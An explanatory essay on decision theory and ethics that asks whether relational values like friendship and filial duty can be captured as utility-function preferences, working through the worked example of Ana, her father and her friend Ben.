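# Can relational values be captured as preferences over relationships?

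## What would it mean to capture a relational value as a preference?

A relational value is the value people find in a relationship itself, or in acting as it requires, beyond what it brings each of them separately. Friendship is the usual example. Two friends get company and help from each other, but few people would agree that this is all a friendship amounts to. Decision theory studies how a person's beliefs and desires should fit together when she chooses. It describes people by their preferences, meaning how they rank the options open to them. Decision theorists and their critics have disagreed for about half a century over whether such a ranking can capture what people value in their friendships, families and communities.

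Suppose Ana looks after her ageing father. On a free Saturday she can sit with him, help her old friend Ben move house, or visit Cal, a stranger who is alone. She ranks the options in that order. She puts her father first because he is her father, not because she believes he needs company more than Cal does; he may well need it less.

Decision theorists reply to the critics that their theory can represent such values. If we describe the options fully enough, so that one is "Ana keeps her own father company" and not merely "an old man has company", a utility function can represent Ana's ranking like anyone else's. Her utilities can then go into a measure of social welfare along with Ben's and Cal's.

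Critics have three replies. First, being a daughter is part of who Ana is, so the relationship helps make her the person whose preferences the theory takes as given. Second, Ana never chose to be a daughter, and what she owes her father does not lapse when she would rather be elsewhere. Third, her friendship with Ben belongs to the two of them together, so it is not the sum of a share for Ana and a share for Ben.

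### Where the dispute arose

In economics, the argument goes back to Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977), which attacked the assumption that people always act in their self-interest. Sen contrasted sympathy with commitment, which is roughly acting on something other than one's own welfare, and concluded that we need a richer structure than a single preference ranking, one that includes rankings of rankings. In the 1980s, communitarian philosophers such as Michael Sandel and Charles Taylor objected to the idea that a self is complete before it has attachments. Care ethicists, many of them influenced by the psychologist Carol Gilligan, based moral thinking on particular relationships of dependence instead of general rules.

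Other traditions have long started from relationships. Metz (2020), in *Relational Normative Economics*, reconstructs an ethic from sub-Saharan ideas of *ubuntu*, or human excellence, which a person achieves by living in communion with others. In this account, communion combines identifying with others and solidarity. People identify with others when they think of themselves as part of a "we", take pride or shame in what the group does, and cooperate on terms everyone can see. Solidarity means sympathizing with others and helping them for their sake. Duties are stronger toward people with whom one has had a longer and stronger communion, so Ana's father and Ben come before Cal. Cal still has a claim, because anyone capable of such relationships has a dignity that entitles him to some help from those who can easily give it. Metz would feed his own children before a stranger's if both were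 equally hungry, but would buy the stranger's children food before buying his own a video game. Ana's order of father, Ben, Cal might therefore change if Cal had nothing to eat. Metz finds related values of harmony in Confucian thought and in the South American idea of *buen vivir*.

The dispute has since reached AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether human preferences are the right target.

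Environmental valuation uses the term "relational values" differently. *Toward a relational biodiversity economics* (Kenter, Carmenta and colleagues, 2025) applies it to people's meaningful and non-substitutable ties to nature, so a second woodland cannot simply replace one that people have such ties to. The philosophers' dispute concerns ties between people, but non-substitutability matters there too, since looking after another old man would not make up for Ana's loss of her father.

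### Preferences and utility functions

A preference compares two options. We write $A \succeq B$ when Ana ranks $A$ at least as high as $B$. If she also ranks $B$ at least as high as $A$, she is indifferent between them. An option's description has to include everything that matters to her, because where she ranks "Saturday with her father" depends on whether he is ill and whether she has promised the day to Ben.

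A utility function $u$ gives each option a number, so that $u(A) \geq u(B)$ exactly when $A \succeq B$. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the ranking is complete (it covers every pair) and transitive (it contains no cycles). The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains why with a sheet of lined paper. Someone writes her options on the lines, with better ones higher up and equally good ones on the same line. Completeness ensures that she can place every option, and transitivity ensures that no option has to go on two lines. She can then number the lines however she likes, as long as higher lines get higher numbers. For Ana's father, Ben and Cal, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 1. Utility in this sense marks only an option's place in a ranking, not a pleasure or benefit that anyone pursues.

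Some economists equate preferences with choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a judgement that helps to explain a choice. The difference matters when people make mistakes. If Ana spends the day with Ben because she wrongly believes that her sister is with their father, her choice does not show that she ranks Ben above her father.

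### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Numbers of this kind give the order of Ana's options and nothing about the distances between them. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to measure the distances with gambles. Let $F$, $B$ and $C$ stand for Saturday with her father, with Ben and with Cal. Imagine that Ana can either have $B$ for certain or enter a lottery that yields $F$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. Suppose that she is indifferent when $p = 3/4$. Setting $u(C) = 0$ and $u(F) = 1$ then gives

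$$u(B) = \tfrac{3}{4} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 0 = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

On this scale, Ben is three quarters of the way up from Cal to her father. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, as it is on a thermometer. Multiplying each number by 4 and adding 1 gives 1, 4 and 5, which carry the same information.

The calculation assumes that Ana values a lottery at its expected utility, the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences fit that assumption. There are four conditions:

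- **Completeness.** For any two options, Ana prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$.
- **Continuity.** If $A \succeq B \succeq C$, some probability $p$ makes her indifferent between $B$ for certain and a lottery that yields $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.
- **Independence.** If $A \succeq B$, then mixing each of them with the same chance of the same third option leaves their order as it was.

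A person's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if some function $u$ exists such that she ranks lotteries by $EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k)$, where $p_k$ is the probability of outcome $O_k$. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. This representation theorem establishes that the numbers exist, but not whether anyone has them in mind.

Each condition is disputed, and some of the objections apply to people like Ana. She may have no settled view of how a month of her father's care compares with a twenty-year friendship. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires her to have one, and most decision theorists ask only that she could form one without violating the other conditions. Transitivity has a stronger defence, which is that someone with circular preferences will pay a little for each of a series of swaps and end up with what she started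 with, but less money.

Continuity fails if Ana refuses every gamble that carries any chance of abandoning her father. The usual reply is that people who say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars do cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note.

Maurice Allais's lotteries provide evidence against independence. Many people prefer a certain 2,400 dollars to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. When the 66 per cent chance of 2,400 is removed from both options, many of the same people switch, preferring a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400. The switch violates independence, yet many of those who make it see nothing irrational in it.

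None of the four conditions restricts what a person may care about, so Ana's devotion to her father meets them as easily as a miser's devotion to gold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that utility must ignore ethical considerations, and attributes this to the selfish preferences that fill economic models. In *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham teach game theory students that even a "self-interested" agent need not care only about itself; it acts on its own view of which states of the world are good. *Expected utility agent*, from the alignment literature, includes "selfishness, altruism, or paperclips" among the values that utilities might reflect.

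### Self-regarding and all-things-considered preferences

Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the word "preference". A self-regarding preference ranks options only by how well the person's own life goes. An all-things-considered preference ranks them by everything she takes to be relevant, including moral and social concerns. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Bonnie, who would have liked to go out with her friends but had promised to babysit. In everyday speech, Bonnie preferred to go out but stayed home anyway, whereas an economist would say that she preferred to stay home, because she had promised.

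Many critics target self-regarding preferences. Sen did so in 1977, as do Kenter and colleagues when they complain that conventional environmental economics assumes people are self-interested and allows for altruism only as a contribution to the altruist's own utility. The complaint is right about a model that uses Ana's own comfort to predict how she spends her Saturdays. But many defenders of decision theory never held that model, and they can accept every example of self-sacrifice the critics produce. From here on, "preference" alone means an all-things-considered preference.

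One drawback of the wider meaning is that it makes it nearly a truism that Ana did what she most preferred. Whatever sways her choice, apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do, counts as part of her preferences by definition, so only a random slip could make the claim false. The wider meaning also doesn't satisfy every critic. Metz calls a theory individualist if it grounds moral standing in features of a being that make no essential reference to anyone else. By that test utilitarianism is as individualist as egoism, because it counts everyone but counts each person's pleasure or satisfied desire separately. A critic of this sort can grant that Ana's utility function is entirely generous and still think that it leaves out the relationship.

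### Four senses of "capture"

Whether a utility function leaves out the relationship depends on what it must do to capture a value. The later sections test four possible requirements, and meeting one does not guarantee meeting the others.

**Representation** is the weakest requirement. The function only has to rank Ana's acts correctly, and it will if her preferences meet the four conditions. The danger is that this is too easy to achieve. Suppose Ana ranks her father above Ben and Ben above Cal, but Cal above her father, because a direct comparison with a man who has nobody makes her ashamed of staying at home. Her preferences form a cycle, but it disappears if we split "Saturday with her father" into two options, one for when Ben is the alternative and one for when Cal is. The same method would remove almost any inconsistency. To prevent this, the philosopher John Broome treats two outcomes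 as different only if it is rational to have a preference between them. That requires a view about which things are worth caring about, which the four conditions do not provide. Most people would let Ana distinguish her own father from somebody else's, but fewer would let her distinguish a Saturday with him from an otherwise identical one that she chose over a different alternative.

**Explanation** requires an account of why she acts. Ana might sit with her father out of love, because she promised her dying mother that she would, because she worries about what the neighbours will say, or because she hopes to inherit the house. The numbers could be 1, 3/4 and 0 in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that expected utility theory cannot describe a person's reasons for her preferences, and points to a framework by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that adds them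 by making preferences depend on the properties a person sees in each option. In such a model, the property "he is my father" would explain Ana's preference, which the utility number would represent.

**Guidance** concerns whether Ana could use the function to deliberate. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces philosophers' interest in the theory to two lines of thought, one about how people ought to act and the other about what their actions reveal about their minds. A function that helps an observer interpret Ana's actions may be of little use to her in deciding how to act. Her all-things-considered ranking already includes her father's claim on her, so she cannot use the ranking to find out how strong that claim is. She has to settle that first, by thinking about him and what she owes him. Once she has, the arithmetic helps. With the numbers above, a lottery that gives her an 80 per cent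 chance of the day with her father, and otherwise a day with Cal, has an expected utility of 0.8. That is higher than the 0.75 of a certain day with Ben, which she might not have seen without the calculation.

**Aggregation** requires that Ana's utility can be added to other people's without distorting the total. The theorem leaves the zero and unit of each person's scale to convention, so Ana and Ben may not have equally much at stake even if each has an option worth 1 and an option worth 0. The best option might be something Ana has always wanted, but only the least bad of several poor options for Ben. Adding their utilities therefore takes a further assumption about how the two scales compare. John Harsanyi's theorem derives a weighted sum of utilities from conditions on individual and social rankings, but it does not by itself settle the weights. Because Ana's relational values make part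 of her utility depend on how her father fares, a total that includes both her utility and his may also count his welfare twice.

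## How does a utility function represent care for a person or a relationship?

The numbers 1, 3/4 and 0 show how Ana ranks her Saturdays and the size of the gaps in utility between them, but not what she cares about in each. To represent care, economists write utility as a formula whose inputs can be the money other people receive, how well their lives go, or the state of a friendship. The choice of inputs determines how much of Ana's relationships the formula can represent.

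### Caring about what other people receive

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes. Suppose that $n$ people receive payments $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Person $i$'s utility is

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max\{x_j - x_i,\, 0\} - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max\{x_i - x_j,\, 0\}.$$

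The term $x_i$ is her own money. The sum after $\alpha_i$ adds up how far she is behind each person who has more, and the sum after $\beta_i$ adds up how far she is ahead of each person who has less. Dividing by $n-1$ turns the sums into averages, so inequality doesn't count for more just because the group is larger.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta_i \leq \alpha_i$, because people usually mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1. With two people and $\beta_i = 0.5$, someone who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other, since the gift costs her a dollar but narrows the gap by two. At $\beta_i = 1$ she would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce her lead, which seems implausible. They set no upper limit on $\alpha_i$. Someone with $\alpha_i = 4$ is willing to give up a dollar if that takes 1.25 dollars from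 a person who has more.

The formula explains behaviour that puzzled economists in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount. Under the formula, a responder offered 20 dollars out of 100 gets a utility of $20 - 60\alpha$ by accepting and 0 by refusing, so she refuses if $\alpha$ is above 1/3. In experiments in several countries, proposers hardly ever offered less than 20 per cent, most offered between 40 and 50 per cent, and responders often refused low offers. The pattern held in Indonesia when the stake was worth three months' income.

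The formula is a poor model of friendship, though. With her own income fixed, Ana's utility is highest when the other person earns the same as she does, so if Ben's income matched hers, she would be sorry to hear that he had got a pay rise. The formula also treats everyone else alike, so Ana's utility would not change if Ben and Cal exchanged incomes. Fehr and Schmidt designed it for laboratory subjects who know nothing about one another, for whom equal treatment is a sensible assumption. We could give Ana a separate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each person, with a negative $\alpha$ for her father so that she enjoys his doing better than she does. That would represent her favouring him, but the formula would not include her reason for doing so.

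### Are generous choices consistent?

No utility function can represent a giver whose choices contradict one another. To fit a well-behaved utility function, choices must satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) looked for contradictions in a modified dictator game, in which one subject divides money with another who has no say. They varied the amount to be divided and the price of giving, which is how much the giver must give up for the other person to gain a dollar.

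In an invented example of the test, Ana first divides 12 dollars between herself and another person, keeping 2 and giving 10. Later she has 8 dollars, and the other person receives 2 dollars for each one she gives up. She keeps 6 and gives up 2, so the other person gets 4. In the first round she could have kept 6 and given 4 with money left over, so she seems to prefer 2 and 10 to 6 and 4. In the second round she chose 6 and 4, even though she could have had 2 and 10 with money left over. No utility function that rises with both people's money fits both choices.

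More than 98 per cent of the subjects Andreoni and Miller observed made choices consistent with such a function. Eckel (2021) concluded in a later review, *Giving according to GARP*, that gifts responded to the price of giving and the sum available much as purchases do. Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits extended the experiment with a graphical interface that let each subject make many choices. This makes the test harder to pass, because a subject has more chances to contradict herself when the budgets overlap more often. Most of their subjects still came close to full consistency.

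The results count against the suggestion that people give in such games only because they misunderstand the rules, since someone choosing at random would probably make inconsistent choices. They are not evidence of altruism, because a subject who keeps every dollar in every round is also consistent. When Andreoni and Miller ask whether altruistic behaviour is "indeed self-interested", they mean only whether it fits a well-behaved ranking.

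The evidence is even weaker for relational values, because the recipient was another subject in the experiment, not a father or an old friend. A closer test would have Ana divide money with her father, then Ben, then Cal, and would have to account for her history with each of them. If she gave Ben a large share in May and a small one in June, she might look inconsistent until we learned that he had lied to her in between.

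### Caring about how other people fare

Money is a rough guide to what Ana wants for Ben. She wants his life to go well, and it goes better for him when hers does. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be their private welfare, meaning how well each life goes before any concern for others is added. If Ana gives weight $a$ to Ben's utility, and he gives weight $b$ to hers, then

$$U_A = x_A + a\,U_B, \qquad U_B = x_B + b\,U_A.$$

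Economists call these interdependent utilities. Each depends on the other, but substituting one equation into the other unwinds the loop:

$$U_A = \frac{x_A + a\,x_B}{1 - ab}, \qquad U_B = \frac{x_B + b\,x_A}{1 - ab}.$$

With $a = b = 0.5$, $x_A = 10$ and $x_B = 4$, Ana's utility is $12/0.75 = 16$ and Ben's is $9/0.75 = 12$. We can also reach these values in steps. Ana and Ben start at 10 and 4. At each step, we add half of the other person's previous level to each person's starting value. This gives 12 and 9, then 14.5 and 10, then 15 and 11.25, and the levels keep approaching 16 and 12.

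In *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) distinguish concern for another person's private welfare alone from concern for their overall welfare. When two friends go out to dinner, Ana might care only about how much Ben enjoys his food, or she might care about everything that makes the evening good for him, including his pleasure in her company. Simon and colleagues prefer the wider version because they think it better reflects respect for another person's preferences. If both friends care in this way, each one's utility depends on the other's, and they prove conditions under which this circular dependence can be resolved.

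With two people, the loop doesn't change Ana's choices. The factor $1/(1-ab)$ multiplies her whole utility, and a positive multiplier leaves her ranking unchanged, so she chooses as if she were maximizing $x_A + 0.5\,x_B$. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*, an informal essay, also puts weights directly on private welfare. Its example is a mother who gives a weight of 1/2 to her partner and to each child, and 1/10,000 to everyone outside the family.

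Adding a third person makes more difference. Suppose that Ben gives a weight of 0.5 to his sister Dora, whom Ana has never met. If we leave aside what Ben and Dora feel about Ana, her utility becomes $x_A + 0.5\,x_B + 0.25\,x_D$. It now depends on how Dora's life goes, even though Ana gives Dora no weight directly. Many people do come to care about a friend's family in roughly this way, and the model derives this from who cares about whom.

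If we read the utilities as levels of happiness, more love can leave both people worse off, as the economists Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark pointed out. Suppose Ben is deeply unhappy, with $x_B = -20$, while $x_A = 10$ and $b = 0.5$. If Ana doesn't care about him, her utility is 10 and his is −15. If her weight on him rises to 0.5, her utility falls to 0, and his falls to −20 because he cares about her and she is now less happy.

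### When love is too strong for the equations

The formulas give strange results once $ab$ exceeds 1. With $a = b = 2$ and private welfare again at 10 and 4, the solution is $U_A = -6$ and $U_B = -8$. If Ana's private welfare rises from 10 to 13, both utilities fall, to −7 and −10, so two people who enjoy life and love each other appear to be better off with less of what they enjoy.

Theodore Bergstrom turned this into a puzzle in *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989). Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other, and each can read the other's happiness from a gauge called a "hedonimeter". If they love each other so strongly that $ab$ exceeds 1, the equations imply that they would rather have less spaghetti. The problem is that happiness never settles at such weights. With weights of 2, Ana and Ben go from 10 and 4 to 18 and 24, then to 58 and 40, then to 90 and 120.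 Negative numbers solve the equations, but Ana and Ben could not reach them by responding to each other.

To exclude such cases, economists require the system to be coherent, which means roughly that any given private welfare leads to one definite level of utility for each person. For two people who wish each other well, this requires $ab < 1$. For larger groups, Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. His condition is met whenever each person's weights on the others add up to less than 1. A group can be incoherent even if every pair in it would be coherent alone. If Ana, Ben and Dora each give each of the other two a weight of 0.6, any pair alone would be coherent, because $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36 < 1$. But with all three, each person's weights add up to 1.2, and their utilities grow without limit.

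A person can coherently care more about someone else than about herself. A mother could give her child a weight of 3 if the child gave her 0.2, because the product, 0.6, is below 1. Two people can also each put the other first. If Romeo and Juliet each put a weight of 2 on the other's private welfare instead of the other's total utility, there is no loop and their preferences don't reverse. Both want more spaghetti, and each wants the other to have the larger plate. The paradox comes from modeling their love as a weight on total utility.

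Some incoherent systems may well describe real couples. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, the equations have two solutions, one with both utilities at 0 and one with both at 1. The same circumstances can then leave a couple either happy together or miserable together, so no single number can represent how well those circumstances suit them.

### When people affect one another only through their welfare

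Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, study situations in which each person's payoff depends on her own action and on other people's payoffs, but not directly on what others do. They prove that every equilibrium is Pareto optimal if the situation is coherent, for the whole group and for every subgroup, and if payoffs respond continuously to one another. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only her own action. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off.

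The result is surprising because people who choose separately often reach an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have reached together. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, two housemates each decide whether to clean. If both clean, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 2. If only one cleans, the cleaner gets 1 and the other gets 4. Whatever the other does, each does better by not cleaning, so neither cleans, although both would prefer a clean house.

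Ray and Vohra show that no coherent and continuous system of payoffs that depend only on payoffs can reproduce this game. If one could, each housemate's payoff when both clean would be a continuous function $f$ of the other's, with $f(3) = 3$. In the messy house, both get 2. If one housemate could gain by cleaning while the other's payoff stayed at 2, they would still gain after the other's payoff adjusted, and the mess would not be an equilibrium. So $f(2)$ is at most 2. Coherence also prevents payoffs from falling without limit, which requires $f(u)$ to be greater than $u$ when $u$ is very low. Since $f$ is continuous, $f(e) = e$ for some number $e$ at or below 2. Two housemates who both clean could therefore get $e$ each or 3 each, but coherence allows only one solution.

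Informally, once someone has chosen the action that is best for her, changing it slightly barely changes her payoff. If she affects others only through her payoff, the change barely affects them either, so a planner has no neglected harm or benefit to correct.

The theorem requires people to be coherent, but they don't have to be kind. Ray and Vohra give the example of Hatfield and McCoy, who like whiskey but hate each other so much that each one's payoff is his own whiskey minus twice the other's payoff. Each can drink at most one unit. Because each payoff depends on the other, drinking lowers the drinker's own payoff, so neither drinks and both end up with 0. If each drank a full unit, both would get 1/3. The theorem doesn't apply to them because their hatred is too strong for coherence.

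Ray and Vohra don't suggest that their conditions are common. In *Affective interdependence and welfare*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023) extend the result to some lopsided relationships, such as the mother with a weight of 3 on her child. They also explain that earlier economists had found inefficiency among people who care about one another because, in those cases, one person's action affected another directly. In Kenneth Arrow's model of gifts among three people, for example, a gift reaches the recipient whether or not the giver is any happier for it.

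The same thing can happen in a loving family. Suppose a visit to Ana's father lowers the visitor's own welfare by 3 and raises his by 4, and Ana and her sister each give his welfare a weight of 0.5. A visit is worth only 2 to the daughter who makes it, less than the 3 she gives up, so neither goes. If both went, he would gain 8, which is worth 4 to each of them, and each would be better off by 1. Both daughters care about him, but neither counts what her visit is worth to her sister.

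A utility function restricted to payoffs leaves out much of what people value in relationships. If Ben lies to Ana, the lie matters to her even if it makes neither of them worse off in any other way. A promise he keeps may matter more to her than a larger favour from someone else.

### Adding the relationship to the function

The obvious repair is to give the function another input for the state of the relationship. With $r$ for the state of Ana's friendship with Ben, her utility might be

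$$U_A = x_A + a\,U_B + c\,r.$$

Suppose Ben is in hospital and a volunteer visitor would cheer him up as much as Ana would. If Ana cares only about his welfare and her own, and the trip is a nuisance, she should let the volunteer go instead. With the term $c\,r$, her utility function can also represent a desire to be the one at his bedside. The four conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allow an input like this.

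It is harder to say what $r$ measures. Part of what Ana values is that Ben visits because he cares about her, so $r$ has to reflect his reasons as well as his behaviour. If it counted only the hours they spend together and the favours they do each other, Ana could pay someone to provide both and still not have a friend. It also has to reflect Ana's reasons, since a visit she makes out of guilt is worth less to the friendship than one she makes gladly. To give $r$ a value that includes everything that matters, someone must first decide what makes a friendship good.

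The new input also takes Ana and Ben outside Ray and Vohra's theorem, because Ben's actions now affect Ana's utility directly. Suppose they have quarrelled, the friendship will recover only if both make an effort, and either would feel humiliated by trying alone. If each expects the other to stay silent, each does best to stay silent too, so silence is an equilibrium, although both would prefer to reconcile. Even if the utility function represents how much each of them wants the friendship back, wanting it is not enough to restore it.

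### Ranking partners and groups

In some models, people rank relationships directly. One example is stable matching, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962. A dance class might have equal numbers of leaders and followers, each of whom ranks everyone in the other group and prefers any partner to none. A matching is stable if no leader and follower would both prefer each other to their current partners.

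Gale and Shapley showed that a stable matching always exists by describing a way to find one. Each leader asks the follower he likes best. Each follower provisionally keeps her best offer so far and turns down the rest. The rejected leaders then ask their next choices, and this repeats until everyone has a partner. If a leader still prefers another follower to his partner, he has already asked her, and she rejected him for someone she liked better.

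Biologists have also used matching theory to study how animals choose mates. Carl Bergstrom and Leslie Real explain in *Towards a theory of mutual mate choice* (2000) that earlier models usually assumed either that all females ranked the males alike or that only one sex chose, and that field studies suggest both assumptions often fail. Matching theory requires neither assumption.

Hedonic coalition games extend the idea to groups. Each person ranks the groups she could belong to, such as bands or shared houses, by who else is in them. In some of these games, no grouping is stable. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cal are travelling together, the only cabin sleeps two, and nobody wants to be left out. Ana would most like to share with Ben, Ben with Cal, and Cal with Ana. Whichever two take the cabin, one of them would rather share with the person left out, who would accept. Each person's preferences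 are consistent and can be represented by a utility function, but no arrangement is stable.

Unlike the inequity formula, these models let Ana care about Ben in particular. But they usually fix her ranking of people beforehand, whereas in life she ranks Ben highly partly because they became friends. In these models, a relationship is also secure only as long as neither person finds someone they prefer who is willing to accept them.

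### Would Ana trade Ben for a slightly better friend?

Suppose Ana meets Dan, who is a little funnier and more helpful than her friend Ben, and free on more evenings. If Ben enters her utility function only as a source of company and help, she should replace him with Dan. Most people would think that someone who did that had never been much of a friend. Critics take this as evidence that a utility function misrepresents friendship, because it treats friends as interchangeable sources of benefits.

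Defenders reply that Ana's preference is for Ben himself and the twenty years they have shared, not for a friend with certain qualities, so Dan cannot satisfy it. This reply succeeds as far as representation goes, even when the alternative is a perfect copy of Ben, with his sense of humour and false memories of the same twenty years. Ana can rank the real Ben above the copy, and John Broome's test allows her to treat them as different options if it is rational to care which of them actually shared those years with her.

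The reply is weaker as an explanation. "Because he is Ben" would be just as true if Ana had met him yesterday, so the name alone cannot account for her loyalty. Their history is a better candidate, but if Ana values shared history as such, the problem returns. Suppose Eve, whom she has known for thirty years, moves back to town, and Ana has time for only one close friend. If more history is better, she should drop Ben for Eve. But she might be delighted to see Eve and still not regard the extra ten years as a reason to abandon Ben. Her history with Ben is a reason to stand by him, not something she wants to maximize.

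If a friendship has finite value in a utility function, a good enough alternative can also outweigh it. Suppose Ben's company is worth 5 to Ana, their history 6, and Dan's company 7. She keeps Ben by 11 to 7, but a newcomer whose company was worth 12 would displace him. A defender can answer that friendships do have limits. People move to another city for a job and let old friendships lapse, and Ana might well give Ben up if he became cruel. A finite value is more realistic than an infinite one, which would also violate continuity.

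The critic can still object to how the numbers describe the exchange. If Ana left Ben for the newcomer, she would gain a point on her scale but lose something that the newcomer's company does not make up for, whereas someone who switches to a better brand of coffee loses nothing worth regretting. A defender can add a penalty for ending a friendship, and if the penalty is large enough, the function will rank keeping Ben as a friend higher. But Ana has to judge the size of the penalty, as she does the strength of her father's claim, before the function can use it.

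Consulting the utility function might itself damage Ana's friendship with Ben. If she compared him with everyone she met, and he found out, the friendship would be worth less to both of them. Her utility function therefore gives her a reason not to consult it when she meets Dan. Defenders can accept this, because the function could still represent her loyalty without guiding it. An observer could use it to predict that she will keep Ben as a friend.

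## Can every relational duty be rewritten as a preference?

Ana is loyal to Ben partly because she likes him. Her duty to her father looks less like a preference, because she ought to visit him even on days when she would much rather not. Defenders of decision theory treat this duty the same way they treat her preferences, by describing the outcome more fully. If it is wrong for Ana to leave her father alone, the outcome "a daughter leaves her own father alone" ranks low.

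Philosophers call this consequentializing, which means rewriting a moral theory so that the act it requires always has the best-ranked outcome. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to take the features of an action that the theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that an outcome includes everything that would be the case if the person acted, including the act itself.

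The entry uses the Ten Commandments as an example. We rank outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above outcomes in which she breaks one, so her duty to honour her parents becomes a reason to prefer the outcome in which she honours them. The same procedure should work for any theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, as long as the sorting is regular enough to form a ranking. Dreier thinks every plausible moral theory meets this condition.

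### One neglected father or two

In a harder case, someone is neglected whatever Ana does. Femi and Gus, two acquaintances of Ana's, also have ageing fathers, and neither plans to visit this weekend. Ana could talk them both into going, but that would take her the whole weekend and leave her own father alone. Suppose that the three fathers are equally lonely and that each child who stays away is guilty of neglect. On the usual view, Ana should still go to her father, because she must not neglect him even to prevent two other people from neglecting theirs.

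A neutral ranking, the same for everyone, cannot easily deliver this verdict. If it ranks outcomes by the number of neglected fathers, one is better than two, and Ana should spend the weekend on Femi and Gus. Treating neglect by one's own child as especially terrible doesn't help, because every neglected father in either outcome is neglected by his own child. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, considers a last resort in a parallel case about murder, which here would mean ranking Ana's neglect as worse than Femi's and Gus's together. But Ana is not special, since Femi must not neglect his father to prevent Ana and Gus from neglecting theirs, either.

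Let $\{A\}$ be the outcome in which only Ana neglects her father, $\{F,G\}$ the one in which Femi and Gus do, and so on, and write $X \prec Y$ when $X$ ranks below $Y$. Ana's duty requires $\{A\} \prec \{F,G\}$, and Femi's requires $\{F\} \prec \{A,G\}$. If an additional neglected father always makes things worse, then

$$\{A\} \prec \{F,G\} \prec \{F\} \prec \{A,G\} \prec \{A\}.$$

The outcome in which only Ana neglects her father would have to rank below itself.

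The contradiction disappears if each person has a separate ranking. Suppose that in Ana's ranking her own neglect counts for −3 and anyone else's for −1. Visiting her father then scores −2, because Femi and Gus stay at home, and persuading them scores −3. In Femi's ranking, his own neglect counts for −3. Such a ranking is agent-relative because it refers essentially to the person who acts. It also allows for duties that can be outweighed. If Ana could persuade four people instead of two, visiting her father would score −4, so she should leave him for the weekend and persuade them.

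Some philosophers think a neutral ranking can succeed. Dougherty (2011) argues in *Agent-neutral deontology* that some duty-based theories are neutral between agents. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard defends a view on which neutral value is consistent with constraints like Ana's. The view distinguishes outcomes partly by how the person acting thinks of them, so even for Ana, "I neglect my father" need not be the same outcome as "Ana neglects her father". This moves the reference to oneself from the ranking into the descriptions of the outcomes.

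### Honouring and promoting

Promoting a kind of relationship means trying to bring about as many good examples of it as possible, no matter whose they are, while honouring a relationship means doing what it requires of you. If Ana wanted to promote filial devotion, she would leave her father and try to encourage such devotion in Femi and Gus. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a "utilitarianism of rights", under which people should violate a right whenever doing so would reduce the total number of violations. Under a utilitarianism of friendship, Ana should similarly betray Ben if that would keep two other pairs of friends together.

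In *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, Hurley develops an argument from Bernard Williams about people committed to staying loyal to their friends even though others will betray theirs. Hurley is willing to grant that the world is better, other things being equal, when fewer people betray their friends. But someone who values loyalty in this way already accepts a limit on what she may do to improve the world. Including loyalty in a neutral total of value therefore does not support the idea that she should maximize that total.

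Even an agent-relative ranking can turn honouring a value into promoting it. Suppose that if Ana lies to Ben today, she will avoid telling him two lies next month. A ranking that gives extra weight to her own lies places lying today above honesty, because she then tells fewer lies overall. If she ought to be honest with him now, the ranking has to give extra weight to what she does now. Some defenders accept this and make value relative to times as well as agents. With enough references to particular agents and times, a ranking can reproduce honouring, but it looks less and less like a description of how Ana wants the world to be.

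### Which properties matter, and how they matter

In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) apply their property-based account of preferences to moral theories. In their framework, a theory specifies which properties of the options matter in a given context, and its weighing relation specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every available alternative.

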